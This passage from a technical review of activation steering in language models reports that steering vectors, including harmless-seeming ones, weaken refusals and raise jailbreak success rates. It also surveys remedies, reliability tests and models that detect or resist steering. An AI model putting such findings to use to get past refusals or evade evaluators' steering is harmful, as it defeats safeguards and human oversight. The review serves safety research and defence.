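| Affine concept editing | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Linear artificial tomography | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

Only two of the 15 combinations exceed 1. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on balance. (Siu and colleagues interpret a negative ratio as entanglement growing by more than the target improved, but that would give a ratio between 0 and 1. Entanglement is never negative, so a negative ratio means that the target itself got worse.)

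When the target was unsupported factual claims, PCA and contrastive activation addition each raised Llama's accuracy to about one and a half times its starting level, while Gemma and Qwen barely responded. PCA also made Llama contradict a supplied text less often, but contrastive activation addition made it do so more often. Hallucination steering also shifted the models' political views unpredictably. In the version of the study for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Siu and colleagues report shifts ranging from 21% to the right to 19% to the left, depending on the model.

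The most worrying result came from conditional steering, which is meant to limit side effects. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama from contradicting supplied texts, the model refused fewer harmful requests, became much more biased and did worse on moral dilemmas.

### Random vectors and harmless concepts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of the damage depends on what a vector represents. They steered with 1,000 random directions, which represent nothing in particular, and with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. The unsteered models refused all of them. A language model judged whether each steered answer gave real help with the request, and gibberish counted as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with the label on 94 of them.

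Random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. (The first version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%.) The average over all requests was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's compliance averaged 13% on requests involving fraud and 0.1% on those involving sexual content or economic harm. At the strength used for Llama in this test, MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%.

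Steering with features made Llama comply with requests at much the same rate as steering with random vectors. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made it comply with at least one of the 100 requests. At least five requests succeeded with 353 of the features and 387 of the random vectors. (One caption still gives 668 instead of 353.) The worst feature, which made Llama comply with 35 requests, represents modal verbs such as "might".

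On a single request, with the same layer and strength, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did. Over the full set, the average for features was also 4.6%, although that test used a later layer. A harmless label is therefore no evidence that a feature is safe to steer with. However, steering with such a feature doesn't seem to add much to the risk of steering with any vector at that strength.

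Korznikov and colleagues used a public steering service to amplify a brand identity feature in Llama, then asked for a scam email. The reply began with a refusal but went on to provide a scam email as a "sample". An evaluation that detects refusals by matching phrases could count this reply as a refusal.

### Vectors from harmless data

Developers are unlikely to deploy random vectors. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. A compliance vector, meant to reduce needless refusals, was computed from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful reply. A formatting vector, meant to make the model answer in JSON (a standard data format), was computed from requests with and without a formatting instruction. The simulated attackers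 could send prompts to the steered model but could not see or change the vector.

Both vectors worked as intended. The share of answers in valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, and Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. But the compliance vector made Llama-3 much less safe for little benefit. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero and raised compliance with openly harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%.

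The compliance vector's effect is not very surprising, because that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, and the experimenters applied it to every request. The JSON result is harder to dismiss, since the contrast data had nothing to do with refusing. On Llama-2, steering for JSON formatting alone raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

Steering also helped automated jailbreak methods, which repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the model's replies. One such method succeeded on 77% of harmful requests against the unsteered Llama-2, compared with 89% under JSON steering and 95% under compliance steering. Two other methods showed smaller increases, but they were tested on only 50 requests. Under JSON steering, their success rates rose by 4 and 6 points, which is weak evidence because it represents only two and three more successes.

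Even a small loss of resistance matters against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If steering raises the chance per attempt to 3%, the chance of at least one success rises to 46%.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Xiong and colleagues explain the damage by the way a model starts its answer. They split the probability of an answer to a given prompt into two factors:

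P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(remaining tokens, given the first k)

According to earlier research they cite, safety training acts mainly on the first factor. A reply that starts with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure" will probably continue as an answer. JSON steering may therefore weaken refusals just by making the reply start with an opening brace instead of an apology, even if it doesn't affect the model's representation of harm.

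Suppose an unsteered model opens with a refusal on 98% of harmful requests and complies with 90% of the rest, or about 2% of all harmful requests. If steering reduces refusing openings to 60% and changes nothing else, compliance rises to 36%.

To test the explanation, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a loss of refusal from any cause would show up at the start of a harmful answer. A more direct test would be to steer only the first few tokens in one run and only the later ones in another.

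They also used t-SNE to plot activations from layer 30 in two dimensions and drew a line separating harmful from harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. These percentages are hard to interpret because t-SNE distorts distances and nothing shows that the line marks where the model switches between refusing and complying.

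The ICML version of *Steering Externalities* adds truthfulness and reasoning vectors to those found to weaken safety. A developer who steers a model towards true answers should therefore test its refusals again.

### Damage that direct requests don't reveal

Asking openly harmful questions was enough to expose the damage in Xiong and colleagues' models. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found cases where it was not. They use the term specificity for how far steering changes only what it is meant to change, and they distinguish three kinds:

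- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. If the aim is to reduce over-refusal, the model should still refuse openly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives harder conditions, such as a jailbreak that disguises the harmful request.

For each kind of specificity, they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score. They reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks, of which only two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

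Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods, including difference in means, a linear probe and vectors trained by gradient descent, to reduce over-refusal in chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. All five reduced over-refusal but made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Each method would still have passed the usual checks, because the models largely kept their general abilities and their refusals of openly harmful requests.

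The threshold picture of refusal suggests why. Suppose a model refuses any request whose position along the refusal direction is above 2, and steering against over-refusal lowers every position by 1:

| Request | Position before → after | Model's response before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming | 2.5 → 1.5 | Refuses → answers |
| Openly harmful | 4 → 3 | Refuses → refuses |
| Harmful and disguised | 2.3 → 1.3 | Refuses → answers |

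Testing with openly harmful requests won't reveal that steering has weakened refusal, because the model refuses them by a wide margin and still refuses when that margin shrinks. The same weakening can make the model comply with disguised requests, which it only narrowly refused before steering.

The second application was steering a model to follow a supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in training, which can be useful when the text is more recent than the training data. Steering made the models follow the text more often, and they still answered accurately from memory when given no text. But irrelevant or misleading texts also influenced them more. Steering away from refusal has much the same weakness, since both kinds of steering change how a model responds to bad inputs as well as good ones.

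### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a group at the Technical University of Munich argues that steering weakens safety when the vector points partly against the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues reject this explanation for their own results. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the explanation is right, removing the part of the vector that opposes refusal should prevent the loss of safety.

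The Munich group used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests, both alone and with two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points, but steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%.

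It was hard to predict from a trait's name how steering would affect jailbreak resistance. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak, as did a vector for hostility to LGBTQ people.

The group then compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to the refusal direction r. They defined the effect as the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between adding the vector and subtracting it, per unit of strength, and fitted a straight line:

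effect = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

effect ≈ γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

Similarity to the refusal direction accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Each correlation seems to be based on only about nine vectors, judging from the reported correlation and p-value for Qwen 3B, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, chance is unlikely to produce such a strong pattern in five models. Removing the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction also consistently reduced the vector's effect on attack success, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation.

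The fitted line was much steeper for larger models. For Qwen 32B, γ₁ was −193, so a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular one. The Munich group concludes that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But part of the difference may come from vector length, because cosine similarity doesn't measure length and a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength.

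Korznikov and colleagues measured the same similarity for their 30 most harmful features and found an average of only 0.027. If overlap with the refusal direction caused the damage, the similarities for the worst features should all have the same sign, but among the seven features with the highest counts, four were positive and three negative.

The small overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction probably does not explain the compliance, even though the vectors were long. At the strength used for Llama, an overlap of 0.027 moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 2% of the activation's usual length. The overlaps also had mixed signs, and a push towards refusal should not produce compliance. Supposing that several directions control refusal does not help much either, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 3.5% of a random vector's length typically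 lies within any fixed set of five directions.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest instead that steering disrupts the computation that leads to a refusal. In their tests, random vectors did the most damage in the early and middle layers and much less near the end. This pattern is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't show which computation is disrupted.

The two groups' measurements differ in ways that largely remove the contradiction:

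| | *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | A few trait vectors per model, from contrast pairs | 1,000 random vectors and 1,000 features |
| Requests in the main analysis | Harmful requests with a simple jailbreak | Harmful requests alone |
| Push in the main analysis | Up to 1.5 times the vector's own length | On Llama, 0.75 times the average activation's length |
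| Effect measured | Difference between adding and subtracting | Average compliance after adding |

The last row matters most because it shows that the Munich formula can't detect damage that occurs whichever way the vector points. If a vector raises attack success from 10% to 30% both when added and when subtracted, the two changes cancel and the formula gives an effect of zero.

An average over random vectors misses any harm that reverses when the vector's sign is flipped. A random vector and its negative are equally likely to be drawn, so this harm cancels out. The average measures only the damage that does not depend on the sign, which the Munich formula leaves out.

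Both groups can be right, because overlap with the refusal direction seems to explain why one trait vector is more dangerous than another, while strong steering in any direction also adds some risk. For a vector from contrast pairs, overlap may be the larger problem, since the effects in the Munich tests were often several times greater than those of random steering. But this comparison is rough because the models, steering strengths and requests also differed.

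The risk from a large push also varies between vectors. If each feature had an independent 4.6% chance of making Llama comply with each request, only about nine of the 1,000 features would never have made it comply with any of the 100 requests. The actual number was 183, while the worst feature made Llama comply with 35 requests. Some features are evidently more harmful than others across many requests, for a reason other than overlap with the refusal direction. They may disturb the model more, which Korznikov and colleagues could check by comparing each feature's compliance rate with the KL divergence it causes.

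To settle the remaining question, researchers could remove the refusal component from a set of trait vectors, steer with what is left, and compare the damage with that caused by random vectors of the same length. If both explanations hold, the damage should fall to roughly the level of random steering but not to zero.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to apply directional ablation to the steering vector itself, which removes its component along the refusal direction r (rescaled to length 1):

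v′ = v − (v·r)r

For example, if v = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), then v′ = (3, 0), which keeps the push towards the trait and drops the push away from refusal. The Munich group found that this reduced steering's effect on attack success, even where that effect had made a model safer. The adjustment takes little compute, so it can reasonably be tried on any vector not meant to affect refusals. But if the aim is to reduce over-refusal, it may remove much of the intended effect.

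Goyal and Daumé tested a more selective version, called partial orthogonalisation. It computes separate directions for over-refusal and true refusal, then removes from the over-refusal direction the component it shares with the true-refusal direction. They also built versions of the other four methods designed to preserve true refusals. None of these changes prevented the rise in successful jailbreaks. A true-refusal direction computed from openly harmful requests may not help preserve refusals of disguised ones.

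Another approach, which Xiong and colleagues tried in a preliminary test, is to build the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. A model steered with this vector resisted direct harmful requests and automated jailbreaks better than one steered with the original compliance vector, and it remained as useful on harmless requests. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for replacing an existing vector. The experimenter specifies how the model should behave on each of two sets of prompts, and the method searches for a vector that fits both, without training the model. It is designed for useful vectors that weaken safety and for refusal vectors that cause over-refusal.

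Siu and colleagues tested two remedies that apply to any vector. The first is their KL limit on ordinary instructions, and removing it often more than doubled entanglement. The second is to steer only when a condition holds. When the target was harmful compliance, conditional steering worked as well as unrestricted steering and caused much less entanglement. It did badly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so steering switched on too often. It also did not protect Llama, whose refusals weakened under conditional steering against hallucination.

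### How many requests a check needs

A test of 100 harmful requests can miss a low rate of compliance. If steering makes a model comply with 1% of harmful requests, the test will show no failures 37% of the time. If the test shows no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The requests also need to cover many subjects. Random vectors made Llama comply with some requests about fraud, but testing the same vectors only on requests about economic harm would have found almost no compliance.

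A short screening test is not enough. Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that made Llama comply with a request in one category was at most slightly more likely than average to do so in another. A developer therefore has to test the vector they will deploy, at its final strength, on a broad set of both open and disguised requests. They should also test the unsteered model on the same requests. They should run an automated jailbreak method from scratch on each model, because testing the steered model with prompts adapted to the unsteered one may understate its weakness.

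Random vectors of equal length can also help show how to fix weakened refusals. If they weaken refusals as much as the steering vector does, the steering is probably too strong, and lowering its strength or setting a stricter condition for applying it should help. If the steering vector weakens refusals more than they do, the first thing to check is its overlap with the refusal direction.

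## Testing whether the effect holds on new inputs and models

Most reported gains from steering are averages over a test set. An average can rise even if the vector has no effect on some inputs and worsens the model's responses to others.

Suppose an experimenter tries an honesty vector on 100 prompts and measures how far it moves the model towards the honest answer on each. The score rises by 2 on 60 prompts, stays the same on 25 and falls by 3 on 15. The average change is

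(60 × 2 + 25 × 0 − 15 × 3) / 100 = 0.75

A vector that raises the average score by 0.75 but lowers the scores on 15 prompts is much riskier to deploy than one that raises every score by 0.75. If the 15 prompts share a topic, people who ask about that topic will get a less honest model, and the average won't show it. With a refusal vector, an attacker could search for those prompts. Experimenters should therefore report the share of inputs that get worse as well as the average.

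Chance can also produce these reversals. Suppose steering has no effect on a prompt that the model answers honestly half the time. If we sample one answer with steering and one without, the prompt will seem to improve a quarter of the time and to get worse another quarter. Sampling many answers per prompt reduces this noise, and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed answers with and without steering avoids it.

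### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to measure this variation, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, which covered personality traits, attitudes to AI risk, sycophancy and TruthfulQA. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they computed

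propensity = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is the steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way. Slopes varied widely within datasets, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative ones.

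The answer format caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the wanted answer was "A" as often as "B", but many vectors still worked better with one letter than with the other. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently depending on which letter is wanted. For example, a vector with a slope of 3 when the wanted answer is "A" and −1 when it is "B" has an average slope of 1, even though steering backfires on half of the questions.

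Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested 36 datasets on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, though this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They also tried seven ways of writing the contrast prompts. All seven moved answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best, even though vectors built from the same examples could be nearly perpendicular (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86).

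Collecting more examples probably won't remove the reversals. Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector from every random sample of 200 to 500 examples, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The average was already well estimated, but steering with it still failed on many questions.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A higher strength of 8 almost always changed the logits, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

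### Changing the prompt

A deployed vector has to work under system prompts and user instructions that its designer never saw. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, in the system prompt or before the question. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

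These correlations overstate how well the effects transferred. If every effect halved under a new prompt, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be perfect. On average, the effects did shrink, especially on Qwen.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, though the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the quality of transfer). This is inconvenient for safety work because developers want an honesty vector to work under a prompt that makes the model lie, where the model behaves differently than under the prompt used to build the vector.

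### From multiple choice to written answers

A few months after Tan and colleagues' paper, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) argued that the usual tests overstated what steering could do. It called for tests that use open-ended contexts like those in the real application, consider the model's probabilities, allow comparison between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

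One of their examples shows why the context matters. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, here meaning accepting changes to itself, and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model agreed when it had two lettered options to choose from, but without them it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

For their own test, they had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 prompts per behaviour, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They measured how steering changed Llama's likelihood of producing each continuation. The table gives the average change in rescaled log-likelihood for the hardest quarter of cases, where the unsteered model most favoured the unwanted text or least favoured the wanted text.

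| Steering | Wanted continuations | Unwanted continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention for truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Contrastive activation addition against hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition for corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition for myopia (preferring immediate rewards) | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Myopia steering made the wanted text less likely, but it reduced the likelihood of the unwanted text more. A measure based only on the difference between the two columns, like the propensity score above, would therefore count it as a success. The truthfulness result is more convincing because the wanted text became more likely and the unwanted text less likely.

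The test doesn't fully meet its own standard, because Llama only scored text that GPT-4 had written. Later honesty studies, such as the one by Herbster and colleagues, score the steered model's own answers, but research on reliability still relies heavily on multiple-choice questions.

### Predicting which vectors will work

If experimenters could predict failures from the activations, they could drop a bad vector before running a full test. Braun and colleagues' finding that agreement and separation in the contrast data predict success came from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended it to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, including five on truthfulness and seven on safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

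SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

In the earlier two-number example, the honest and dishonest averages are 2 apart, so the numerator is 2² = 4. If the variances add up to 1 within each class, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If they add up to 8, the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25, and the two classes overlap heavily.

Across models, datasets and layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation may arise because both measures depend on the length of v. The ratio includes that length, and steerability is the effect per unit of strength, so a longer v tends to score higher. But the average cosine similarity between v and the individual pair differences doesn't depend on the length of v, and it predicted steerability nearly as well.

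Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction. In those activations, the ratio mostly tracked how closely v matched that direction. With real data, a low ratio is more informative than a high one, as with the simpler checks on contrast pairs.

Another approach uses the logit lens to check whether a concept is already readable at a given layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied it at each layer and scored how often the correct next word ranked first. Across 24 two-answer concepts, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. The concept of a place's continent scored about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points on Llama-8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05 and hardly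 responded to steering. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the effects on Llama-8B almost as well, so a small model may be enough for screening.

The method also gives a reason to question the usual practice of steering middle layers. On Gemma-2-2B, the factual concepts became readable only in the last third of the layers, and steering the middle layer had no effect. A search for the best layer to steer for factual answers should therefore include late layers. But these tests all used facts that fit into one token. On five more varied tasks, including arithmetic and analogies, the correlation between concepts fell to 0.18, which is no better than chance, so there is little reason to expect the score to work for honesty.

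*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard one must push a refusal-related sparse autoencoder feature to raise refusals by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours needed a weaker push. This makes sense geometrically, because if two unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. If the neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up.

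The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.55 on Gemma-2-9B but was only −0.16 to −0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the ranking of the features that worked. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects. Crowded features are the easiest to steer, so they may well also cause the most side effects.

These methods all predict an average, so none can identify the 15 prompts in the opening example. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made predictions for individual answers in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered. Only 11 to 23% were successful, depending on the model and method, though these figures include strengths that were much too low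 or too high.

They then trained a classifier to predict the label from activations at no more than the first six tokens, with and without steering. On concepts absent from its training data, it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7. This score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averages over the three labels, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier is accurate enough to narrow a search over steering strengths, but it would miss too many bad answers to serve as a safeguard. The concepts mostly concerned format, style and topic, so the classifier would need to be tested separately on honesty and refusal vectors.

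### Other model families

A steering vector normally works only on the model it came from. It can still work after that model is fine-tuned, as Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector did, but testing a method on another model family requires building a new vector there. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy to steer on Llama and Qwen (rank correlation 0.77) and concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, though two models are limited evidence for that.

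Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method they tested, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours tokens whose probability has grown, without adding a vector. Its designers had tested it only on the first Llama family. In the new tests, it raised Llama 7B's MC1 score on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%, and Pythia 6.9B's from 23% to 26%. Five other models' scores did not change and three fell, including Qwen 2 72B's, which went from 44% to 39%. These were the best results from a search over settings.

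The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, into activations that should make the model do the task without seeing the examples. The table shows how many model-task pairs recovered a given share of the accuracy reached with five examples in the prompt.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
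|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Task vectors were more stable on larger models and worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear architectural pattern that explained the failures, and they could not confirm their hypotheses about training. None of the three methods uses an honesty or refusal vector, so the failure rates don't apply directly to those vectors. But they are a good reason not to assume that a result on Llama will hold on Qwen.

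### What a model says about itself and what it does

Steering can also change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the same vectors in two situations on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: answering personality and risk questionnaires, and playing two games from psychology. In these games, a player can keep turning cards or pumping a balloon for more reward, at a growing risk of losing it.

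The vectors were built in nine ways, and an effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met this threshold.

| Source of the vector | Questionnaires | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking character or personality | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
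| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Vectors from character descriptions made a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks, even at higher strengths. Vectors from instructions seemed to change both how the model described itself and how much risk it took. But some of those instructions told the model to turn as many cards as possible, so the vectors could work by making it favour large numbers. After the experimenters removed twelve directions for cues of this kind, only 32% of the effect on the games remained.

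The directions that changed how the model described itself were nearly perpendicular to those that changed how it played. Removing one group from the other left 92 to 102% of the effect. Combining the two could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

Testing honesty only through a model's answers can therefore mislead. A vector built from descriptions of an honest assistant might make a model promise to report its mistakes without making it report them. In AuditBench, honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, as one would expect from a vector that changes self-description. MASK is a better test than a questionnaire because it gives the model a reason to lie, but it also scores only statements. Experimenters can compare an agent's report with a log of its actions, for example by letting a software test fail and checking whether the agent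 mentions it.

However, steering impostors towards honesty in Among Us changed who won, so honesty vectors can affect what models do. What a model says and what it does may also be easier to separate for risk-taking than for honesty, since lying is itself done with words. Kocielnik and colleagues studied only single decisions, not long agent tasks.

Vectors taken from a model's behavior can also lose most of their effect on a new task. Those taken from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A vector that stops an agent from hiding failed tests might not stop it from inventing expenses.

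### Models that correct for steering

Some models resist steering partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the question. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and amplified a feature for body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

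Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved 3.8% of its steered answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Adding an instruction to get back on track when off topic raised the 70B model's rate to 14.8%. The counts include only restarts that the model announced, so silent corrections could be more common.

The model may be responding more to the strange text than to the steering. An unsteered copy, given an off-topic opening to continue, corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases. However, the preceding on-topic text could not fully explain how well the steered model stayed on topic after it restarted.

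McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same resistance could undo helpful steering. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with honesty or refusal vectors, whose effects are less obvious than an off-topic remark about body positions. Until someone does, it makes sense to score the beginning and end of a long answer separately, since a test of only the first sentence would miss a later reversal.

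A model that can detect steering is not necessarily better at resisting it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when they were being steered. The best model detected steering in 95.5% of cases with new concepts and raised no false alarms on unsteered controls, so an evaluator who uses steering to test a model can't assume that the model is unable to detect it. On a set of factual questions, however, the fine-tuned models were 4 to 25 points more susceptible to steering than before.

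### Reasoning models, mixtures of experts and larger models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of the steering research on these models concerns the length and style of that chain. *VERS* (2026) cites methods that shorten it and others that change how often the model expresses uncertainty or backtracks.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* is the closest work to honesty. Nguyen and Cox (2026) gave models questions with a cue pointing to an answer, and steered them to acknowledge the cue in their reasoning when they used it. This worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. On that model, the effect carried over to other kinds of cue and other datasets, and four ways of building the vector worked about equally well. One vector's transfer to new cues and datasets is encouraging, but the failures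 on the two smaller models are a reason for caution. There is still little evidence on whether an honesty or refusal vector keeps working through thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a different problem. As *MASCing* (2026) explains, a router in such a model scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token and uses only the highest-scoring ones. Ignoring rescaling, the scores are a matrix W times the activation, so adding a steering vector changes them:

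W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

In a mixture-of-experts model, steering can change which expert the router picks. If two experts score 2.0 and 1.8, and steering adds 0.5 to only the second score, the router switches to the second expert. The layer then computes something different, so a small increase in the steering strength α can cause a sudden change in behaviour. *MASCing* steers by masking experts, while *RARE* (2026) aims to separate steering from routing. Almost all the honesty and refusal results described so far come from models without experts, and they may not carry over to models with them.

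Steering evidently still works at 70 billion parameters, but nobody has shown a consistent trend with model size. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that refusal steering had less effect on larger models. Its fitted curve has three adjustable numbers and seems to rest on three models, so it is weak evidence about other sizes. Billa found more steerable concepts in larger Pythia models, up to about 3 billion parameters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports positive effects on held-out data for all five models it tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters, and storing one model's weights at lower precision barely changed the result.

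There are no published tests of honesty and refusal vectors on models with more than about 72 billion parameters. Software may be one reason. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source steering libraries don't yet support large models whose computation is split across many processors.

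## Choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Even when a steering vector works on new inputs, a few sentences in the prompt might work better. Fine-tuning might too, though it usually takes more resources. Prompting and fine-tuning have outperformed steering in most direct comparisons, but steering did better in some, and several of the vectors that did worse had obvious weaknesses.

### AxBench

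*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary ones. The contrast-based methods computed their vectors from both sets of responses, and the fine-tuning methods trained on the responses that contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to place before the user's request.

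A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for addressing the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A vector that makes the model mention the bridge in every sentence without addressing the question therefore scores zero. The experimenters tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five requests and reported its score on five others.

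| Overall score (0 to 2) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Probe weights | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

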